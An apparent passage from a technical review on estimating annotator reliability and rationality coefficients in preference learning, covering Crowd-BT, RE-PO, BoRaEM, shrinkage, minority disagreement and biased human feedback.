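A pooled learner can tolerate a change that affects every source equally, because the ratios between sources stay the same, but uneven changes cause errors. For example, someone who moves from a simple grid to a real robot arm may become far worse at demonstrations but stay just as good at comparisons. The old ratio would then give the demonstrations too much weight.

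AI judges provide the best evidence on this, and it is mostly discouraging. The correction used by Lee and colleagues still works when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where they clearly depend on more. He measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's calibration for the other could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model is worse. On mathematics questions the two scores were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40, and the corrections worked fairly well.

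Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied 1,176 transfers from one task to another, using thirteen judges and eight kinds of task. Each judge stated a probability that an answer was correct. One correction multiplied the log-odds of these probabilities by a constant, just as β multiplies a reward gap. When fitted on only 16 labels from the new task, it had a harm rate of 9%, compared with 34% for a correction fitted on a different task. The two corrections were not quite the same, since the second also allowed a constant shift. Twelve of the judges had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger judges may be steadier.

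They also prove that labels from an old task, together with unlabelled data from a new one, cannot guarantee good calibration on the new task without further assumptions. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) lists finding a single calibration that works across tasks as an open problem. For AI judges, the practical solution is to buy a few expert labels for each new task. This is not possible when the reward is one person's own preferences, because nobody else knows the right answers.

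## The view that reliability can be inferred from agreement between sources

When nobody knows the right answers, the only evidence of people's reliability is the answers they give. Supporters of joint estimation argue that this evidence is often enough. If people share a reward and make mistakes independently, careful people will mostly agree with each other, and a careless person will often disagree with all of them.

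Suppose three annotators answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The first two agree with each other on 82 questions, and the third agrees with each of them on 58. If all three do better than guessing and their mistakes are independent, we can work out their accuracies without knowing the right answer to any question. The only accuracies that fit are 90% for the first two and 60% for the third. Two people who are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so they agree on 82.

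### From patient records to paired comparisons

The idea goes back to medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records in which observers make mistakes and the true answer is unavailable. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates, which shows how likely the observer is to record each answer for each possible true answer. They estimated these tables with expectation–maximisation (EM), which they called slow but sure. EM alternates between using the current error rates to calculate how likely each possible true answer is and using those probabilities to update the error rates.

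Their model treats every question separately, so it can check an observer only on questions that others have also answered. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) removes this limit for comparisons by giving each item a score, which plays the role of its reward. If one annotator compares A with B and B with C, and another compares only A with C, the model can still check the two annotators against each other, because all three answers depend on the same three scores.

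Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a correctness probability η:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = η · σ(gap) + (1 − η) · σ(−gap).

Here gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry probability with β = 1. A Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 produces a preference, which the annotator reports with probability η and reverses otherwise. An annotator with η = 0.5 gives each answer half the time whatever the rewards are, so the learner ignores that annotator's answers. If η is close to 0, the annotator nearly always reverses the preference, and the learner can recover it by reversing the annotator's answer.

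Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternating between estimating the scores with the η values fixed and estimating the η values with the scores fixed. The result can depend on the starting point, so they recommend starting every annotator at η = 1, which makes the first round an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. They recommend using gold questions only if bad annotators are common. Gold questions don't require experts, since a designer could treat a pair as gold if more than ten annotators have compared it and at least 90% of them agree.

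The scores can become infinite, just as β did for a person with a perfect calibration score. Crowd-BT prevents this by giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against a fixed reference item.

### Correctness probability or scaled reward

The main alternative is to multiply the reward gap by the source's rationality coefficient:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(β · gap).

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derive this formula from a simple account of judgment. Each person sees each item's true score plus random error, and picks the item that looks better. More accurate people have smaller errors. The formula follows exactly if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side.

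The two formulas make similar predictions when the gap is small but not when it is large. An annotator's accuracy never exceeds 90% with η = 0.9, but it reaches 99.3% at a gap of 5 with β = 1.

They also differ in what a mistake implies about its source. The table shows how many times more likely a mistake is from a poor source (η = 0.6 or β = 0.1) than from a good one (η = 0.9 or β = 1). The "Fixed accuracy" column is for a model in the style of Dawid and Skene, where a source is equally likely to be right on every question.

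| Reward gap | Fixed accuracy | Crowd-BT | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 56 |

A model with fixed accuracy lowers its estimate of a source's reliability as much for getting a nearly equal pair wrong as for getting an obvious pair wrong. Under the scaled-reward formula, a mistake at a reward gap of 0.2 is almost no evidence about the source, while a mistake at a gap of 5 is strong evidence that the source is poor. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows that each answer changes the estimate of β by the prediction error multiplied by the reward gap, which is why an answer about two nearly equal options hardly changes it. Crowd-BT also penalizes mistakes on close calls less, because it assumes that the underlying preference is itself close to random there, but in this example a mistake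 can never count against a source by more than a factor of four.

Which formula is better depends on why people make mistakes. Suppose an annotator answers 20 questions, each with a gap of 5, and gets one wrong by clicking the wrong button. The scaled-reward estimate is β̂ = ln(19) / 5 ≈ 0.59, which predicts 64% accuracy at a gap of 1. If the annotator actually has β = 1 and misclicks 5% of the time, the true accuracy is 71%, which is exactly what Crowd-BT predicts with η = 0.95. But Crowd-BT would underrate someone who struggles with subtle differences but never misses an obvious one.

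Chen and colleagues also argued for η on the grounds that an earlier model, which described annotators by how noisy they were, could not distinguish someone who guesses from someone who is consistently wrong. Jin and colleagues solve this problem by allowing β to be negative, so that β = 0 describes a guesser and β = −1 describes someone who tends to choose the worse option.

Jin and colleagues object that Crowd-BT is hard to extend beyond two options, which matters for a learner that combines several types of feedback. Its formula needs each choice to have a single opposite, and a person's choice of one trajectory out of a hundred has none. The scaled-reward formula avoids this problem because it is the two-option case of the Boltzmann formula, which works for any number of options.

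### One step of expectation–maximisation

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use Crowd-BT's formula to train language models. Their method works with several training algorithms, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward of a response depends on how much more likely the response is under the model being trained than under the original model. The model being trained therefore also provides a Bradley–Terry probability p for each reported preference.

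The expectation step calculates the chance w that a label is correct:

w = p · η / (p · η + (1 − p) · (1 − η)).

Suppose an annotator prefers response A, but the model gives that preference a probability of only 0.3. If the annotator has η = 0.9, then w = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79, so the label keeps most of its weight because the annotator's record outweighs the model's low probability. If η = 0.6, then w = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) ≈ 0.39, so the label is more likely wrong than right.

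The maximisation step has two parts. One trains the language model on both possible preferences, weighting the reported one by w and the opposite one by 1 − w. A label with w = 0.39 therefore counts more for the opposite preference than for the reported one. The other part sets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. For example, an annotator with three labels with confidences of 0.79, 0.95 and 0.96 gets an η of 0.90. In practice, RE-PO updates η after every small batch, moving it a tenth of the way toward that batch's average.

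Training moves p toward w, and w is always above p when an annotator does better than guessing (η above 0.5). Cao and colleagues' statement that a low w reverses the direction of training is therefore not quite right for such an annotator. In the example, the less reliable annotator's label still raises p, but only toward 0.39, while the more reliable annotator's label raises it toward 0.79. Ordinary DPO would push p toward 1 in both cases. Most of the protection against bad labels therefore comes from weakening them, and only annotators with η below 0.5 have their labels reversed.

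RE-PO can detect mistaken labels. In one example, the prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses gave the right number and then an explanation, but the one labelled as better also added a long series of invented problems and solutions. RE-PO gave this label a confidence of about 0.04.

### What RE-PO achieved

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with four training algorithms. They measured success on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with reference responses. The figures below are win rates adjusted for the judge's preference for longer responses.

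The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral-7B, where the win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. But the data for these experiments did not identify the annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. With only one η to estimate, RE-PO can give less weight to individual labels to which the model assigns a low probability, but it cannot estimate whether one annotator is more reliable than another. Label smoothing, a simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and algorithm.

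The gain also depended heavily on the initial value of η. Starting at 0.9 gave the 35.5%, but starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%, which still beat ordinary DPO, but by less than three points instead of seven.

A better test of joint estimation used MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 annotators gave each label. With a separate η for each annotator, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral-7B. The gains were similar with a different AI judge. However, Cao and colleagues did not report RE-PO's results on this dataset with a single η for all annotators, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from knowing who gave each label.

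RE-PO's estimates also provably converge to each annotator's true η from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model whose preference probabilities already match the true ones. These probabilities can't all be one half, because reliability can't be estimated from questions where both answers are equally likely to be right. Under these conditions, exactly one value of η best fits an annotator's labels, and the updates always converge to it.

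The assumption about the model is very strong. If the learner already knows the true preference probabilities, estimating η is just calibration. Estimating the reward and the reliabilities together is harder because errors in one can reinforce errors in the other. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to place high confidence in wrong labels.

One experiment tested RE-PO's reliability estimates by treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth and adding different amounts of artificial noise to copies of a dataset. The estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities, even with two annotators, only one of whom became noisier. Artificial noise is probably easier to detect than the mistakes of real annotators, who may share the same misconceptions.

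### Estimating β and the reward in turn

Shejole and colleagues use the scaled-reward formula in BoRaEM, their method for ranking items from crowdworkers' comparisons. Estimating β and the rewards together is difficult because the formula multiplies them inside a logistic function. BoRaEM adds a hidden variable for each comparison, which gives the problem simple solutions for either β or the rewards when the other is fixed. Unlike the hidden variable in RE-PO, this variable has no meaning of its own.

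For each comparison, let d be the estimated reward of the item the worker chose minus that of the item they rejected. It is negative if the worker's answer contradicts the current estimate. The expectation step calculates a weight for each comparison,

κ = tanh(β · d / 2) / (2 · β · d),

which is at most 1/4 and falls as β · d moves away from zero. The update for the worker's coefficient is then

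β = Σ d / (2 · Σ κ · d²).

Suppose a worker's current β is 0.8, BoRaEM's starting value, and they have answered three questions with estimated gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5. If only their answer to the question with the gap of 0.5 contradicts the estimated rewards, the d values add up to 2.5 and β rises to about 1.1. If only their answer to the question with the gap of 2 does, the d values add up to −0.5 and β falls to about −0.2. The worker agrees with the estimated rewards on two of the three questions in both cases, but the method treats them as fairly reliable in the first and slightly worse than a guesser in the second.

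BoRaEM then holds every β fixed and solves a set of linear equations for the rewards. Comparisons from workers with β near 0 have almost no influence, and those from workers with a negative β count in reverse. BoRaEM alternates between the two updates until they converge, then recalculates the κ values and starts again. Since only the product of β and the reward gap affects the predictions, it rescales the rewards to a standard size after each round.

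The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the method may stop before reaching the best solution. Shejole and colleagues prove that the solution within each round is close to the best available, but only under restrictive conditions, including that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With β at most 1, even the best worker would then be right no more than 55% of the time, so the theorem covers only crowds whose answers are close to random guesses. The experiments are better evidence of how the method performs on real data.

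The larger of the two real datasets contains 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces looked older. The smaller contains 11,763 comparisons in which 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method put a pair of items in the right order, according to the true ages and reading levels.

| Method | Reliability model | Faces | Reading |
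|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | None | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | Correctness probability | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Jin and colleagues | Scaled reward | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | Scaled reward | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Estimating reliability improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on the face data, compared with between 1.5 and 2 points on the reading data. One reason for the small gain on faces is that the face dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions about faces with large age differences. Most of the remaining workers were presumably competent, so there was little to gain from weighting them.

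Modeling reliability at all made much more difference than which of the two reliability models was used. BoRaEM and the method of Jin and colleagues use the same formula and got almost identical results. Crowd-BT did slightly worse than these two on the faces and slightly better on the reading data. The main practical difference is speed. On the faces, BoRaEM took about 7 seconds, the method of Jin and colleagues took 83, and Crowd-BT took 138.

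Joint estimation was far more useful when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data. Some answered at random, some always favoured the image on one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave wrong answers. As spammers grew to 44.4% of the pool, plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate. BoRaEM and the method of Jin and colleagues held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. These methods may therefore benefit a company that cannot screen its annotators much more than one that already does. But the simulated spammers acted independently, and real workers who copied the same wrong answers would be much harder to detect.

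The extra parameters can also make results worse. In simulations without malicious workers, plain Bradley–Terry beat all the methods that estimate reliability when data were sparse. In one simulation, 500 workers made 2,000 comparisons, or four each on average, which is far too few to estimate someone's reliability. When β ranged from −1 to 1 instead, plain Bradley–Terry did badly however much data it had, because about half of the workers tended to give wrong answers and roughly cancelled out the others.

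### Annotators with few labels

Real crowds usually include many people who have given only a few labels, and a method that uses the reliability estimates for these people uncorrected can go badly wrong. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, encountered this problem with their method, RGPO, which applies the model of Dawid and Skene to language-model data with three possible answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. On MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.646, but some annotators scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that these were mainly people who had labelled very few examples.

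RE-PO gave most annotators in the same dataset a reliability close to 1. RE-PO and RGPO measure different things. RGPO counts ties as a separate answer, so someone guessing at random would average only a third. RE-PO attributes some of the disagreement on close calls to the question instead of the annotator. A reliability score is therefore hard to interpret apart from the model that produced it.

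RGPO estimates reliability before training begins, then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. The difference is modest. With five equally reliable annotators and the paper's main settings, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The method also discards comparisons that it classifies as ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under a simple vote.

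With DPO on Llama-3-8B, RGPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rates were 35.8% and 42.5%, so the estimates seem to account for most of the gain. Some of the gain may come from discarding contested examples, although removing the labels that annotators were least sure about helped less. Results were more mixed on a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where RGPO slightly reduced DPO's score on Arena-Hard. Another dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator, and a "reliable annotator" there may be a mixture of several people.

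The standard remedy for unstable estimates is shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate toward a common value, more strongly when there is less data. BoRaEM shrinks β toward 0 by adding 1 to Σ κ · d² in its update. In the example above, this reduces the worker's new β from 1.1 to 0.59. Shrinking toward 0 is cautious because it treats an unknown worker as a guesser, even though most workers in a typical crowd do better than guessing.

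Another option is to shrink toward the average of the crowd. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for people who rate responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person's estimate becomes a weighted average of their own data and the population's, and the weight on their own data is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is how much people really vary and V is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate. V shrinks as someone gives more ratings, so ω approaches 1.

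The same formula could stabilise estimates of rationality coefficients. With 20 answers each, two equally reliable people might have estimates of 0.7 and 1.4, which would lead the learner to count one twice as heavily as the other. If the crowd's average β is 1, its true standard deviation is 0.3 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, then ω = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25) ≈ 0.26. Shrinkage moves the two estimates to about 0.92 and 1.11, so the learner counts one person only 1.2 times as heavily as the other.

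PEBS corrects for some people giving higher scores than others or using more of the scale. It leaves the reward model unchanged, and Raj did not estimate rationality coefficients. In a test on 1,394 people from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting someone's scores by 8.6% compared with using one scale for everyone. Fitting each person separately without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. Shrinkage helped most for people with little data. PEBS beat using one scale for everyone once it had five ratings per person, while separate fits needed about 20 to match the common scale. PEBS did not predict more accurately which of two responses a person would prefer, because stretching or shifting one person's scale does not change the order of their scores.

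PEBS also made predictions worse for 28.1% of the people in the test. Shrinkage is most likely to harm people who really are unusual but have given too few ratings to show it. Raj warns that these people may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups, and recommends checking how the method affects minority raters when their views matter for the decision.

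## The view that disagreement and bias are not noise

Calibration and joint estimation both assume that each source tries to report a shared reward and sometimes fails. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that every comparison has a true preference, which reflects a real difference in quality between the two responses, even on the controversial topics where annotators disagree most. Some critics reply that people want different things, so a dissenting answer may not be an error. Others argue that people's mistakes are biased in a consistent direction, which a single coefficient cannot describe.

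### How reliability scores treat a minority

Suppose 80% of a crowd holds one set of values and 20% holds another. The two groups disagree on 30% of questions, and everyone reports their own view correctly 90% of the time. With enough people, a model in the style of Dawid and Skene treats the majority's view as the truth. It then estimates an accuracy of 90% for majority members and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% for minority members. If it weights votes by the log-odds of these accuracies, a minority vote counts for 30% of a majority vote, and the minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 7%. This lower weight applies to every question, including the 70% on which minority members are as reliable as everyone else.

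Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a crowd like this, with 150 annotators split 80 to 20 and five labels for each of 500 items. Some annotators often answered at random. As the groups disagreed on more items, five standard methods kept recovering the majority's labels but got more and more of the minority's labels wrong, as any method that produces one label per item must. The reliability estimates also got worse. For MACE, a descendant of Dawid and Skene's model, the correlation between estimated and true reliability was only 0.58, and it was about as low for majority members as for minority members. A designer could therefore easily mistake a good crowd for a poor one.

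Their own model, NUTMEG, raised the correlation to 0.81 by inferring a separate label for each group. Under this model, a person either gives their group's label or answers carelessly, so disagreeing with the whole crowd counts against someone only if they also disagree with their group. The designer has to know who belongs to which group, and the model needs a lot of data for small groups. To recover a group's view 92% of the time, NUTMEG needed five labels per item if the group made up 30% of the crowd, and would have needed more than 15 if it made up 10%.

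With annotators grouped by demographics, NUTMEG's labels for real data helped a model predict how people rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think most of the disagreement about offensiveness was between individuals rather than demographic groups.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tests whether real disagreement is mostly carelessness. It uses HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators label each post and highlight the words that justify their choice. For posts that annotators split between hateful and merely offensive, the study measures overlap as the number of words both people in a pair highlighted, divided by the number that either did. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that was not significant. Someone who had misread a post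 would probably highlight different words. The test cannot rule out every kind of error, because someone who misunderstood the definition of hate speech could highlight the right words and still choose the wrong label.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes answer without having any preference, so some answers may reflect neither error nor distinct values. A β near 0 describes such answers well if they are random, but not if the wording of the question pushes them all the same way.

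Companies often judge the quality of their data by how much annotators agree. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, objects that removing dissenters raises these agreement scores whether or not the dissenters were wrong.

### Which role justifies a reliability weight

Whether dissent should count against an annotator depends on why the designer is consulting annotators. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, annotators who provide evidence, and annotators with authority to decide how the system should behave. Evidence can be about a fact or about what a community believes, and the difference matters for judging reliability. The table gives the role Coyne recommends for each of four questions and what that role implies for a weight based on agreement.

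| Question | Role | Should disagreement lower an annotator's weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgment | Yes, if the annotator disagrees with the designers |
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes, if the other annotators are competent |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | No |
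| Should a chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | No |

When annotators stand in for the designers, a reliability score measures how closely they match them, and gold questions written by the designers are the right test. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT mainly in this category. Its researchers described the system as aligned to their own preferences and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

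Agreement among annotators is useful evidence on factual questions because people who reach the same answer independently are probably right. But when the goal is to learn a community's views, annotators are more like poll respondents, and pollsters do not discount people for having unusual opinions. Giving some annotators more weight can still make sense if the question is "Would most people find this offensive?", because some people predict public opinion better than others.

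Annotators with authority matter because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose members need to be a random or representative sample of the public. Giving less weight to members who disagree with the rest defeats the purpose of such a sample. There is still a case for excluding people who click at random, since their answers express no view, but the designer then needs a test of attention that does not depend on the other annotators' answers.

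Companies often leave the annotator's role unclear. Coyne points out that someone told to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. He suggests this may partly explain why annotators often disagree. If so, a reliability model will give low scores to careful people who guessed a less common role.

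Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different kinds of question. Separate pipelines would also require more than one coefficient per person, but the usual model, as Liu and colleagues note, gives each annotator a single β for all contexts. Choosing the annotators' role can be controversial too. The question of who won the 2020 election has a factual answer, but Coyne assigns it to the authority role because a chatbot's decision to answer or refuse raises issues of democratic legitimacy.

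### What a single reward learns from people who differ

Most developers fit one reward to everyone's answers, though these answers can depend on things missing from the learner's data, such as who is answering or which criterion they are applying. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these things hidden context. A single Bradley–Terry fit to randomly chosen pairs ranks options by how often they win, and they show that this ranking is the Borda count, an old voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics back to Zermelo and note that the rule favours compromise options over ones that some people love and others hate.

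A Borda count depends on how many people prefer an option, but not on how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 20 to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Including it is then better by 3.2 on average. But if everyone answers according to their own interests, 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, and the learned reward is 1.39 lower for including it than for leaving it out.

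Joint estimation can make this worse. If all the questions were like this one, Crowd-BT could fit every answer by giving the high-income users η = 1 and the low-income users η = 0. It would then reverse the low-income users' answers and count them as further votes against mentioning the grants.

A single reward ranks options by their average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Ordinary noise may satisfy this, but the grant example does not, because some users care about the grants far more than about other topics. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

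Knowing who gave which answer helps distinguish disagreement from indifference. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent crowd from one split evenly between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 vote, which looks like β = 0. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions, because a person's first answer helps predict their second only in the divided crowd.

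Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator does the same job as 1/β, but it depends on the responses, so the model can attribute disagreement to a divisive response instead of an unreliable person. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine these means and variances, so the model needs extra reference points.

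They tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons favor the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. They measured how often a reward model preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
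| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of rewards, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of rewards, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the system judged each response cautiously, by the lowest 1% of its possible rewards. Assigning different coefficients to the two halves of the data would be a poor substitute, because neither half is unreliable and giving one more weight moves the result toward a model trained on that half alone.

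### Mistakes that lean the same way

Even people who share a reward can make mistakes that do not cancel out. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases in their coloured grids:

- Short-sighted people have too low a discount factor, γ, so they neglect later rewards.
- People who attend to extremes care about the best moment of a route more than its total reward. A parameter α controls how far ahead they look for that moment.
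- Optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes. They multiply the true probability of each outcome by exp(τ × its value) and rescale the results to add up to 1. A negative τ makes them pessimists.

Each simulated person chose with β = 1 given their distorted view, so the default β̂ = 1 would have been correct without the bias. For demonstrations, fitting β̂ on known rewards reduced regret when the bias was short-sightedness or attention to extremes. It made little difference for optimism, where regret grew as τ moved away from 0.

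In another test, the simulated people were both short-sighted and drawn to extremes. Regret was 0.37 with the default β̂, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 when the learner knew the true biases. Fitting β̂ therefore achieved about four fifths of the improvement that came from knowing the biases, but this fraction is imprecise because each regret figure is uncertain by roughly 0.1.

When a short-sighted person passes up distant rewards, a learner that trusts them too much infers that they don't want those rewards. Lowering β̂ makes the learner allow that the person may have made a mistake, which is why a crude correction can work this well.

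The benefit also depended on the type of feedback. Fitting substantially improved what the learner inferred from short-sighted comparisons, but it barely helped with stops. Some biases affect only one type of feedback. For example, optimism about what will happen distorts a demonstration, which requires planning, but shouldn't affect a comparison of two finished routes. A designer who knows this can ask for comparisons instead of trying to correct the demonstrations.

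Fitting fails when every candidate reward explains the person's behaviour equally well, because Bayes' rule changes the learner's beliefs only if some candidates make that behaviour more likely than others. Ghosal and colleagues measured how far each candidate's predictions were from the biased behaviour. At γ = 0.1, where a reward three steps away counts for only a thousandth of its value, all the candidates fitted well. For extreme optimists and pessimists, with τ = ±40, they all fitted badly. In both cases the true reward had almost no advantage over the others, and adjusting the single parameter β̂ could not change that.

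The short-sighted case would be hard to detect. At γ = 0.1, the Boltzmann model predicted the behaviour accurately and the best-fitting β hardly changed from one reward to another. A designer who checked both the predictions and β would have found nothing wrong, yet the learner still did worse than one that accounted for the bias.

### Irrational behaviour can reveal more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a learner could infer if it knew exactly how a person was irrational. They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including ordinary Boltzmann noise, in small random environments with 64 candidate rewards. For every departure except a model of how people perceive gains and losses, the learner could infer more about the reward from at least some degree of irrationality than from perfectly rational behaviour.

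Behaviour is informative only if it changes with the reward. In one driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four candidate rewards. One who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward weighted speed heavily enough, and merged otherwise. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, which is no better than guessing among four, and about 50% after watching the short-sighted one.

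Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, however small the difference in reward. A Boltzmann-rational person picks it more often when the difference is larger, so their repeated choices show both which option is better and by how much.

This information is useful only to a learner with a suitable model of the person. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences were much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because they haven't considered a larger one further away. The learner then infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

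An imperfect model of the bias can still help. Learners that knew the type of bias but not its strength, or that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, often did better than learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. But these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the bias. With real people, the learner would also have to find out which biases they have.

### Whether a low coefficient is a safe stopgap

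Designers who don't know the bias could set β̂ low. Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β when a good estimate is unavailable, because a learner that trusts a source less stays closer to its prior. Chan and colleagues' results are consistent with this advice. Their learner did badly with a high β̂ of 10, sometimes worse than the prior alone, and a β̂ near 0 would have kept it close to that prior.

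A low β̂ only slows the damage from a consistent bias. In the robot and rug example, each choice of route shifts the log-odds by β̂. If a bias makes someone choose the worse route 60% of the time, n choices shift the log-odds toward the wrong reward by 0.2 × n × β̂ on average. After 50 choices, the odds for the wrong reward are about 22,000 to 1 with β̂ = 1, but only 2.7 to 1 with β̂ = 0.1. After 500 choices, the odds with β̂ = 0.1 also reach 22,000 to 1. A low β̂ is therefore fairly safe for a handful of demonstrations, but offers little protection against a biased source that supplies thousands of labels.

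In some learners, lowering β̂ doesn't even slow the damage from bias. Ghosal and colleagues considered only reward functions of a fixed size, so changing β̂ changed how strongly the evidence counted. A learner with only one source and no limit on reward size compensates for a low β̂ by inferring larger rewards, and the biased ranking stays the same. Ghosal and colleagues themselves warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational and call for better models of bias.

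Horter and colleagues use low coefficients more selectively. A language model checks each comparison for signs of cognitive bias, and the learner lowers β only for the comparisons that seem affected, so the source's other answers keep their influence. Horter and colleagues report that this produced a more rational model even when the training data were strongly biased. The method depends on the language model, which may miss biases it shares with the annotators or mistake unfamiliar values for bias.

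That second mistake matters because a low β̂ is not cautious when people's values differ. Lowering it for the 20% minority in the earlier crowd removes most of the opposing evidence, so the learner moves toward the majority's reward and becomes more confident instead of returning to its prior.

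## What a wrong coefficient does, and how the noisiest source comes to dominate

Wrong coefficients can mislead a learner that pools several sources, even when everyone wants the same thing and makes only random mistakes. A learner with one source and plenty of data is safer, because Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β̂ then only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same result if the learner's range of candidate rewards is wide enough to include the rescaled one.

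Rescaling the rewards cannot correct for two sources with different β values at once. If β̂ is 1 for everyone, a careful person's answers (β = 3) fit best when all rewards are three times their true size, and a careless person's answers (β = 0.1) fit best when all rewards are a tenth of their true size. The learner must fit one reward function to both people's answers, and the source that contributes the most evidence influences it most.

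### Four ways for a noisy source to dominate

A noisy source can dominate the pooled posterior because its β̂ is too high, it supplies more answers, each of its answers contains many choices, or its mistakes carry an unlimited penalty. These problems often occur together but have different remedies.

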